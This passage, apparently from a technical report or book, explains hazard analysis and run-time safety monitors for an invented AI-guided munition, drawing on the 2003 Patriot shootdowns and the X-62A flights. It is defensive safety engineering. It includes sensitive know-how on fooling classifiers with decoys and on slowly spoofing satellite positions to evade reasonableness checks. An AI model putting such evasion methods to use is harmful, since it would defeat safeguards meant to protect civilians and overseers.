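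## Which failure modes must be stated, and how are they found?

Developers can measure how often a classifier mistakes tractors for tanks only after someone has identified that mistake as a possibility. Engineers therefore start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause unintended harm. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each part could fail and what harm could follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from the harm and work back to its causes, and in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the commands that control the system. For the invented munition, each method reveals problems that the other two are likely to miss.

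### From a part to its effects

Engineers begin an FMEA by listing the system's parts and what each is for. They then fill in a table with one row for each way a part could fail to do its job, recording the cause, the effect on the rest of the system and how somebody would notice. They rate each failure for severity and likelihood, and often for how hard it is to detect. They change the design to deal with the worst failures first, then rate those rows again.

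For the munition's battery, one row might describe a cell that loses voltage in the cold. The motor stops and the munition comes down short of its target, perhaps on a house. A voltage sensor gives some warning. Engineers know most of the ways batteries fail because so many have failed.

A row for the classifier that read "wrong label" would be accurate but not much use. A mislabelled training image and a dusty lens can lead to the same wrong label, but they call for different tests. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI by tracing failures to data, models, tools, surroundings, organisations and attackers. Their causes include label noise, shortcut learning (reliance on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer) and miscalibration (scores that do not match actual error rates). For the munition, the table would need at least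 these rows:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the munition | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident misclassification | Some non-targets resemble targets, and high scores do not guarantee accuracy | Nominates a tractor with a score well above the threshold | Compare scores with actual errors, separately for each kind of non-target |
| Reliance on background cues | Most tanks in the training images stood on churned mud | Nominates a tractor on mud and overlooks a tank on tarmac | Photograph the same vehicles against different backgrounds |
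| Distribution shift | The season, the camera or the enemy's equipment has changed since training | Makes more errors, with no sign of a fault | Label and test fresh images from the area; check for unfamiliar images in flight |
| Label error | People mislabelled small or blurred vehicles | Repeats the labellers' mistakes | Have a second team label the images; use vehicles whose identity is known |
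| Missed detection | The object is small or partly hidden, or the threshold is too high | Overlooks a target, or a person close to one | Count misses in scenes with known contents |
| Late output | A cluttered image or an overheated processor slows the computer | Steers towards a position that the vehicle has left | Time the whole system on its real hardware under the heaviest load |
| Deliberate deception | An opponent changes how objects look | Attacks a decoy, or whatever is next to it | Run trials against a team that plays the opponent |
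| Shared errors across a fleet | Every munition carries the same model | Repeats one mistake many times in a single raid | Check whether different munitions get the same objects wrong |

The table needs rows for each function that a learned component performs, because the effect of a missed detection depends on the function. A munition that overlooks a tank doesn't attack it, but if another learned component detects people near the target, its missed detections can kill them.

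Label errors are hard to detect by testing because the test images usually come from the same process as the training images. If the labellers mistook one kind of harvester for a self-propelled gun, the classifier learns the mistake and scores well for repeating it. Mohseni and colleagues cite Tsipras and others, who found that noisy data collection could systematically misalign a training set with the real task.

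Developers can check whether a classifier relies on the background by using software that highlights the parts of an image that influenced its output. Mohseni and colleagues describe developers who did this for a network that steered a car and found that it had learned to use lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. They add that nobody has proved such explanations complete, and that designers mainly use them to improve networks, not to support safety assessments. Testing the classifier on photographs of one tractor on grass, mud and tarmac is cruder, but it gives a result that a safety case can use.

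### When an opponent chooses the images

An opponent can deceive a classifier by disguising a target or by making something else look like one. Disguising a target mostly wastes one of the attacker's munitions, but a convincing decoy beside a farmhouse could draw a strike that kills the family living there.

Mohseni and colleagues report that changes too small for a person to see can make a deep network give the wrong answer. They note that engineers usually treat such attacks as a security problem, not a safety problem. But an opponent who lures a munition onto a farm has also caused an unintended engagement. Laboratory results on deception do not transfer directly to the field, where an opponent must alter a real object that the camera views from changing distances and angles, instead of editing any pixel in an image file. Cruder measures such as disguises, camouflage and decoys require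 no knowledge of the network, and Conn and colleagues warn that a recognition system may itself prompt people to adopt them.

Deception also makes error rates less reliable. If the classifier wrongly nominates one non-target in 10,000, an opponent who discovers what that one looks like can put out fifty of them. The measured rate then no longer predicts how often the classifier will err in use. For this row, it would be more useful for testers to report how much time, skill and access their mock opponent needed to succeed.

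### From the harm back to its causes

Engineers begin a fault tree with one unwanted event, such as the munition attacking a tractor. They write its immediate causes underneath and join them with an AND gate if the event needs all of them, or an OR gate if any one is enough. They repeat this for each cause until they reach basic events, whose probability they can estimate. Finally, they look for the smallest combinations of basic events that would produce the unwanted event. If one basic event is enough, the design has a single point of failure.

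Take the version of the munition that attacks unless the operator objects. It attacks a tractor if the classifier nominates one AND no objection arrives. No objection arrives if the link is down OR the operator looks at the picture and fails to object. The chance of a false nomination was about 2% per sortie. If the link is down 3% of the time and the operator misses 2% of errors, the chance of an attack on a non-target is

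0.0198 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 0.00098,

or about one sortie in 1,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and these probably are not. The operator sees the picture from the same camera as the classifier, so haze that makes a tractor look like a tank to one may do the same to the other. If the operator misses 40% of the errors that the classifier actually makes, the figure becomes

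0.0198 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.60) ≈ 0.0083,

or about one in 120. That is over eight times worse, although the classifier and the link are exactly as reliable as before. Adding a second classifier trained on the same images might help less than expected for the same reason. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes it invalid to multiply their separate reliabilities.

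Such calculations can be wrong even for a part with a physical failure rate. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

A fault tree is good at exposing combinations of failures, which an FMEA tends to miss because engineers consider one row at a time. But the tree contains only the causes that its engineers thought of, and the branch for the classifier stops early because they cannot identify smaller causes in the weights.

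### When nothing has failed

Leveson and Thomas describe an incident in which US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. As part of a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Every part had worked as designed, so an engineer looking for broken parts would have found none.

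Nancy Leveson developed STPA for accidents of this kind. For the munition, an analysis would go roughly as follows:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is the death of someone whom the operator did not intend to attack, and the hazard is an armed munition heading for that person.
2. Draw the control structure. The commander instructs the operator, the operator commands the munition's computer, and the computer steers. Video, position and link status come back the other way.
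3. Go through each command and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why somebody, or some piece of software, might issue the unsafe command or fail to issue a necessary one.

*RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for controllers trained by trial and reward, counts a fifth step, in which engineers turn the findings into safety requirements.

For the third step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways a command can cause a hazard: it is not given, it is given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. An operator's command to abort an attack could cause a hazard in each of these ways. The operator might not send it when the munition is diving at a tractor. The operator might send it and divert the armed munition onto a busy road. It might arrive too late for the munition to turn away. Or the munition might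 treat it as a ten-second pause and resume the attack while a family is still crossing the field.

The command to approve an attack can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the screen lists nominated objects in order of score, and the operator approves number two, a tank. While the command is in transit, the classifier detects another vehicle, the list reorders, and number two becomes a tractor. The command now approves an attack on the tractor, which the operator had deliberately avoided after noticing that the classifier had mislabelled it. The screen, the link and the attack software all met their specifications. Once engineers have seen the problem, it is easy to fix by making each approval refer to a particular object, whatever its place in the list.

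Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to talks at workshops devoted to it, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. STPA also gives no probabilities. *RL-STPA* acknowledges that the steps map clearly onto conventional components but need reinterpreting for trained ones. An analyst can establish that nominating a tractor as a target is unsafe, but to work out why it would happen, which is the fourth step, the analyst has to go back to the training data and the rows of the FMEA.

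According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), engineers who add a safeguard should also repeat the analysis with the new control structure. A new safeguard contributed to a pilot's death in Iraq in 2003.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. People had written the rules Patriot's computer used to classify radar detections, so it was not a learned system. But it was highly automated, and in its automatic mode it fired unless an operator intervened.

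The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Because its criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, they were so broad that the Tornado met them while descending to land.

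The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have prevented the attack. The battery sent an encrypted "Mode 4" signal and got no reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and found that some power failures might not show in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any interrogation during its mission. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but a crew had to know of the failure to use them. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. A power failure might have prevented a Mode 1 reply too, but the board still judged that the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

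The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and this may also be why they lacked the Mode 1 codes. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Tornado's crew had followed the published return route, which planners had drawn up without considering the positions of the Patriot batteries.

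The board listed eight groups of contributory factors. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command instead attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, the device on the aircraft that sends the reply, and found no negligence by the crew. Both accounts identify a real cause, but someone who read only the American one might repair the transponder and leave the broad criteria, the missing codes and the return route unchanged.

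After this incident, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired, so they had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootings for the Army, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that on 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for a missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

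Central Command's summary differs in places. As reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery and then the command centre mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile. A second battery made the same mistake seconds later, and the matching reports made everyone more confident, but the summary did not explain the mistake. The Post also reported that the centre ordered the launch. In the passage quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which is closer to Hawley's version, the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and somebody violated the procedures for doing so. If interference did create the track, the two batteries may have been repeating one error, and their agreement was weak evidence of a real missile.

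In STPA terms, the command "ready" was safe in one mode and lethal in another. The standby rule was a sensible response to the first accident, but it gave an ordinary order a new meaning. Bloomfield and colleagues include this problem, a control that introduces new failures, among the defeaters in their hazard analysis template. (Defeaters are stated reasons why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence insufficient.) They address it by reviewing every control for secondary failures.

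The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign over or near about 60 Patriot units, which engaged nine enemy missiles. The board estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable failure could cause a tragedy. The rate of the two accidents therefore depends on what they are counted against. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts them at 18% of American engagements, two out of eleven. As a share of opportunities to make the mistake, they may have been around one in a million. The crews needed the first figure to know how far to trust a warning on their screens, while a designer comparing classification rules would need the second.

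Both main weaknesses had been seen before. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had also performed badly in many training exercises. Hawley found that Patriot had misclassified aircraft in a series of operational tests, but that developers had not fully fixed the problem or made sure that crews learned of it. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the system targeted friendly aircraft twice in one evaluation in March 2000. Somebody could therefore have written the relevant row of an FMEA three years before the war.

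The Army later improved the classification software and gave battalion headquarters satellite radios, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The software fix carries over least well to a learned classifier, because engineers can tighten a written rule that is too broad but would have to retrain and retest a network. The other problems, such as a fault nobody could see and a safeguard that changed the meaning of an order, could occur in any weapon.

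### Can the list be complete?

The table's eight rows cover only the failure modes that people have thought of, and there may be others. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) raise this objection to proposals to make such weapons safe through testing, because nobody can measure what they do not know to measure. Their paper is a short piece of advocacy with little evidence of its own, but this argument is sound. New failure modes also keep arising during a war. Colijn and Podar give the example of an army that changes its uniforms.

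Bloomfield and colleagues accept that completeness is hard to demonstrate. They ask for "all credible causes", with a justification for any that the analysts leave out, and suggest using simulations and a broad range of experts to find more. Their templates exclude systems with autonomous war-fighting capability. "Credible" is a less adequate standard for those systems, because an opponent may try to cause an event that would hardly ever happen by accident. Conn and colleagues propose a public database of known risks for each autonomous capability and a more confidential one for each weapon, which would at least let developers on one programme learn from unexpected problems in another.

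Engineers can list a component's hazardous outputs without knowing all their causes. The munition's classifier produces a label, a score and a position for each object at a certain time. It can nominate a non-target, miss an object it should have reported, give the wrong position, answer late or not answer at all. Any hazardous failure must take one of these forms, whether the cause is snow, a wrong label in the training data or something nobody has imagined. As long as the position fix is sound, the munition's area check works against all of them.

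This reply works well for a classifier but less well for a learned planner, whose output may be routes and targets for fifty munitions. Most dangerous plans would look reasonable when read line by line. Even for the classifier, knowing that false nominations happen does not help the munition recognise one inside its area. A list of outputs also does not show how often each will occur, or whether its cause will disable a safeguard at the same time.

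Where the likelihood of a machine learning failure is unknown, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest assuming the worst if necessary. For the munition, the worst case is that the classifier nominates all 200 non-targets on a sortie. If the operator independently misses 2% of them, the chance of at least one unintended attack is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, which is too high for anyone to approve the weapon. To claim a lower risk, the developers need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the classifier, or evidence about the causes of its errors and how often they arise. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend limited initial deployment as one source of evidence. For this munition, that could mean flights over real farmland without a warhead, with people checking every nomination.

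## Which behavioural constraints can be enforced while the weapon operates?

Since nobody can list every cause of a classifier's errors, designers also limit what the weapon can do when the classifier is wrong. They use a run-time monitor, a separate and usually conventional function that checks behaviour during operation and can block or replace an action. The invented munition's area check is an example. Whether a monitor can enforce a constraint depends mainly on what it has to detect.

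### Limits to measure and limits to recognise

A clock and a position fix are enough to check the time and area limits, but other constraints depend on recognising something in an image.

| Constraint | What the monitor needs | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside the assigned area | A position fix and a stored boundary | Jamming, false satellite signals, a mistyped boundary |
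| No attack after the time limit | A clock and a predicted time of impact | An unexpected headwind |
| Stay within speed and height limits | An airspeed sensor and an altimeter | A blocked or iced sensor |
| Keep the warhead unarmed on the way to the area | The state of the arming switch, and position | A stuck switch, a false position |
| Make no more than a set number of attacks | A counter | Munitions that lose their links cannot share a count |
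| Attack only armoured vehicles | Recognition of vehicle types | Haze, decoys or gaps in training that also misled the classifier |
| No attack near civilians | Detection of people | The same causes, and people indoors or under trees |
| No attack on people who are surrendering | Interpretation of gestures and context | Few examples to train on, and a poor view from above |

Any of the first five checks can fail, but they rarely fail for the same reason that a classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank, whereas the last three may.

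A limit on the number of attacks is easy to enforce for one munition, which can attack only once. It is harder to enforce for a group of fifty, because munitions without a communications link cannot share a count of attacks already made. The military unit launching them can address this by allocating the permitted attacks before launch, for example by arming only ten of the fifty.

Designers can sometimes replace a constraint that needs recognition with one that needs only measurement. "No attack near civilians" might become "no attack within 300 metres of a building on the map", which the munition can enforce with a position fix, whatever its classifier outputs. The safety case must justify the substitution, because the new rule can fail to protect civilians. The map may be too old to show a refugee camp, and farmers may be working more than 300 metres from any building. The rule also blocks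 some attacks that would endanger no civilians, such as one on a tank parked beside an empty barn.

Measured length can partly substitute for vehicle type. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to an object, and the object's length can be calculated from that distance and its apparent size. An object three metres long is too short to be a main battle tank. But software must first find the object's edges in the image, and that software may also be learned. Surrender has no obvious substitute, since no instrument measures it.

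### How a monitor takes control

In May 2016, a student pilot on a training flight over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. Then the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this incident to introduce a design that also works when a learned component is flying.

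In its simplest form, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, the design works as follows:

1. A primary controller proposes a command. It may be a person or a learned planner, and nobody needs to have verified it fully.
2. A trusted monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state (position, speed and so on) that the command would lead to.
3. If the predicted state is safe, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
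4. If it is not, the switch sends a command from a backup controller instead. The backup is a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, such as "wings level, pull up".
5. A release rule determines when the primary controller gets control back. It may do so as soon as the state is safe again, or only after a further condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

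*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

u_act = u_des if φ₁(x) is in C_S, and u_act = u_b otherwise.

Here x is the present state, u_des is the command the primary controller issues, and φ₁(x) is the state predicted one time step later if that command is applied. C_S is the set of safe states, u_b is the backup command, and u_act is the command that reaches the controls.

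The industry standard ASTM F3269 sets out practices for this arrangement in aircraft with functions too complex to assure in the usual way. The 2017 version covered only drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general.

The monitor's big advantage is that it treats the primary controller as a black box. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the monitor's verification when they change the primary controller. For the munition, the evidence for the area check remains valid after engineers retrain the classifier, as long as nobody changes the check, its sensors or the way the munition flies. In the same paper, Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor is meant to add confidence, and that the primary controller still needs some evidence of its own.

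Bloomfield and colleagues divide the monitor in their safety argument template into three guards, for environment, health and behaviour. In the munition, an environmental guard could check that there is enough daylight, a health guard that the camera is still sending new images, and a behaviour guard that a proposed attack lies inside the area. The template also requires a justification of how the guards fit together, because three guards that each work correctly may still miss a problem, such as mud on half the lens of a working camera in good light.

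### Stopping before the boundary

A monitor that acts only when the munition reaches its boundary acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

They therefore distinguish the constraint set C_A, which contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment, from a smaller safe set C_S inside it. The safe set has to satisfy an invariance condition:

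if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for every later time t.

Here x(t) is the state at time t, and t₀ is the time when the monitor starts. The condition means that a vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it. This holds only under a particular controller, such as full braking, so each safe set comes with its own controller.

Take a quadcopter version of the munition flying straight towards its boundary. Let d be the distance left in metres, v the speed towards the boundary, and a the strongest braking available. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), so the margin is

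h = d − v²/(2a),

and the safe set contains every state in which h is zero or more. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 40 metres. At 60 metres from the boundary the quadcopter has a margin of 20 metres. At 30 metres it has broken no rule yet, but it will.

A Simplex monitor lets the quadcopter fly on at full speed until the next step would use up the margin, then brakes as hard as possible. If the monitor runs ten times a second, that happens about 42 metres out. A control barrier function starts earlier and acts more gently. The function is h itself, and the monitor accepts only commands that satisfy the inequality

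dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small. If it starts at h(0), it can never fall below h(0)e^(−αt), which stays above zero.

To turn this into a limit on commands, let u be the acceleration towards the boundary, which is negative during braking. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

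u ≤ −a + aαh/v.

With α at 0.5 per second and the speed still at 20 metres per second, the limit works out like this:

| Distance to the boundary | Margin h | What the monitor allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Speeding up by at most 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Holding speed but not speeding up |
| 60 m | 20 m | Only braking of 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Only full braking |

Which method suits a weapon is debatable. Hobbs and colleagues associate Simplex designs with chatter, or abrupt back-and-forth switching, and report that barrier methods give smoother commands but need more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a problem of barrier filters too, and recommends Simplex where computing power and time are short. The paper itself proposes a form of Simplex, so its recommendation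 is not neutral. Still, Simplex may suit a cheap munition, because the processor is small and smooth flight matters less with nobody aboard.

The original munition has wings and cannot stop in the air, so its backup manoeuvre is a turn. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 40 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 163 metres. If the munition flies straight at the boundary in still air, it has to begin the turn at least that far away. A tailwind of 15 metres per second carries the munition outwards as it turns, which raises the distance to about 270 metres. If the monitor's model left out this wind, the monitor would start the turn too late and the munition would cross the boundary, even though the mathematics was correct.

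Unlike flying, an attack becomes irreversible at some point, because in the last second of a dive the munition can no longer turn away. The monitor therefore works as an interlock rather than steering continuously, much as a lift's interlock keeps it from moving while its doors are open. Before the dive passes its last abort point, the monitor checks that the predicted impact lies inside the area and before the time limit, with a margin for error. If any check fails, it withholds permission for the attack.

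### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes loading AI agents into the aircraft in early December 2022 and flying them over several days. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that the adversaries and weapons systems on those flights were simulated.

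The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That September, an agent flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to attacking ones. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

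The constraints on the X-62A governed how it flew. The teams wrote safety algorithms for the agents, and the aircraft had a safety trip system that would disconnect the experimental controller at set limits so that one of the two pilots aboard could take over. According to DARPA, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024).

These flights support the case for monitors because limits outside the learned component made rapid retraining practical. Engineers retrained the agents daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trip system with letting the team fly updated agents again within hours. But the final backup was a person in the cockpit, which a munition does not have. The software also kept changing, so the 21 flights are weaker evidence about any one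 version than 21 flights of that version would be.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) later applied barrier functions to the X-62A, but only in simulation, to steer the aircraft away from another while a neural network controller flew it. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues report real flights from September 2024 with a human pilot at the controls. Over five flights and 14 test points, their system limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and held it behind a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map.

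Their system constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It takes the smallest margin h along that predicted path and mixes the two sets of commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup flies the aircraft. The constant β sets how late the change comes.

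The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll into the forbidden airspace, while the system kept the jet flying along the boundary. The geofence and altitude limits held throughout. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the system capped the commanded load and the real aircraft followed commands less closely than the model did. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, and the system stepped in earlier than it needed to.

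A hostile human pilot is a fair but imperfect substitute for a misbehaving network. The monitor works the same way whoever sends the commands, but software can alternate between extreme commands much faster than a pilot can. The guarantee also depends on modelling the jet as a point mass in still air. A light munition in a strong wind would deviate from that model more than an F-16 does.

Two programmes in April 2026 moved closer to combining learned control with limits set by operators. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, in which an AI agent used a live infrared sensor to manoeuvre against a T-38 jet. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes the second programme, which put a third party's autonomous agent on the aircraft and tested safety protocols meant to keep it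 within operators' limits. Ryan does not report how often those rules had to intervene. A safety case would need that count, because a test in which a monitor never intervened shows only that the monitor does not obstruct the agent.

Testing has since spread beyond this aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot aboard who can take back control by flipping a switch.

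These tests provide little evidence about whether a monitor could stop an attack on the wrong object. A monitor can enforce an altitude floor using an altimeter, but to check a target it has to identify the object. The other aircraft in these tests was a known F-16 or T-38 on an organised sortie, so there was hardly any opportunity to nominate the wrong target. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things X-62A flights lacked. The 2026 intercepts used real sensors but still lacked the other two conditions, in which a targeting error is most likely.

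*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a hypothetical example of such a test, in which a monitored neural network flies in formation in daylight, with every scenario planned in advance, no adversary and a safety pilot ready to take over. These narrow conditions are sensible for a first flight, but few of them would hold in a war.

### A second check that also has to recognise things

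Suppose the designers add a second image check to catch the classifier's mistakes. In tests on non-targets, it rejects 95% of them. The classifier makes a false nomination on about 2% of sorties, so the chance that one gets past both would seem to be

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or 0.1% per sortie. As with the operator in the fault tree, though, what matters is the check's miss rate on the objects that the classifier got wrong:

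P(both wrong) = P(classifier wrong) × P(check misses, given that the classifier is wrong).

If haze, mud or mislabelled training images often mislead both the classifier and the second check, the check might miss half of the classifier's errors. The probability of a mistaken attack is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1% per sortie. That is ten times the 0.1% expected if the two erred independently, even though the check still rejects 95% of ordinary non-targets. If every mistaken attack killed someone, the risk would rise from about the top of the "serious" band in MIL-STD-882E to well into "high".

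Even a few shared causes of failure can greatly increase the risk. If one in twenty of the classifier's errors has a cause that always makes the second check fail too, and the check misses 5% of the others, its miss rate on the classifier's errors is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 10%. The risk per sortie then nearly doubles, to 0.2%.

To show that the second check is independent of the classifier, testers have to run it on objects that the classifier wrongly nominated and compare its miss rate with the 5% it shows on ordinary non-targets. At one false nomination per 10,000 non-targets, they need around 200,000 images of non-targets to collect 20 mistakes. An independent check should miss about one of the 20, and the bad check described above should miss about ten. A test of this size would therefore expose gross dependence, but it could not distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 10% one. The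 testers would have to repeat it in haze, at dusk and against decoys, because checks that are independent in good weather may fail together in bad weather.

The design also gives some evidence of independence. A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses a different kind of sensor, such as radar, if a different team trained it on different images with different labels, and if it has its own processor and power supply. Each difference removes some shared causes of failure, but not all. Radar works through haze, but a metal decoy with the right shape may fool both a radar and a camera. Even an independent check doesn't help if it has stopped working without anyone noticing, as the Tornado's transponder probably had in 2003.

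Retraining the classifier matters more here than for the area check, because a new classifier makes different mistakes and the second check may be worse at catching them. The developers would therefore have to repeat the test of independence after each retraining, even if they haven't changed the second check.

### Needless blocking

A monitor can also wrongly block attacks on real targets. Suppose the second check rejects 10% of real armoured vehicles, and the classifier correctly nominates one such vehicle on every sortie. Over 1,000 sorties, the check would prevent about 19 attacks on non-targets if it were independent, or 10 if it missed half of them. It would also block 100 attacks that the commander wanted. Many commanders would accept that trade-off while searching farmland for stray vehicles, but perhaps not while tanks were overrunning their own troops.

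Auto GCAS was designed to avoid needless intervention. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out how late the system could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The tests led to a design rule that the system should act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

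That order of priorities suits a jet whose pilot is nearly always conscious and wants to avoid the ground. It suits a weapon less well, because needless interventions annoy the operator but missed ones harm someone else. Auto GCAS also has an off switch and a setting with smaller safety margins, and the switch helped win pilots' trust. If the munition had either, the safety case could count the monitor's protection only for the share of sorties on which units left it on with full margins.

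### False positions and conflicting limits

Designers can catch false satellite positions with what Hobbs and colleagues call "reasonableness checks", which reject data outside a plausible range. For example, the monitor can reject a position that jumps two kilometres in a second. A patient opponent would instead shift the position by one metre per second, too slowly for the check to detect. After ten minutes, the munition would be 600 metres from its computed position.

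The munition can compare the satellite position with an independent estimate, such as one from its own motion sensors. Estimates from these sensors drift, quickly if the sensors are cheap, so the comparison has to tolerate a growing difference. An opponent can therefore shift the satellite position without being detected if the shift stays within that tolerance. Developers can at least state in the safety case how large a false shift could go unnoticed, and move the boundary inward by that much.

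A failed monitor should have a different effect in a weapon than in a fighter. If a subsystem that Auto GCAS relies on has failed, the pilot flies without Auto GCAS. It must not start a recovery, because bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. If the munition's area check fails, the munition must not attack, because nothing would keep its attacks inside the area. Designers must decide separately what the munition should do instead.

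Limits can also conflict. Singletary and colleagues combine theirs by taking the smallest of the separate margins, which works only if some manoeuvre satisfies all the limits at once. Suppose the assigned area is a strip 250 metres wide with a closed end. The winged munition can turn away from either side while there is room on the other. But at 40 metres per second and 45 degrees of bank, a U-turn is about 326 metres across, so once the munition nears the end of the strip it must cross a boundary. Planners can find this problem before launch by checking whether the area has room for a full circle, which the munition could also fly while it waits.

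Other conflicts have no geometric solution. If the time limit expires over a village, the munition is no longer allowed to attack, cannot stay in the air for ever and should not come down there. A designer has to build in a ranking of those limits in advance. Because the ranking is partly a decision about whom to put at risk, it should come from the commander's side, not from whoever writes the monitor.

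### Rules that resist code

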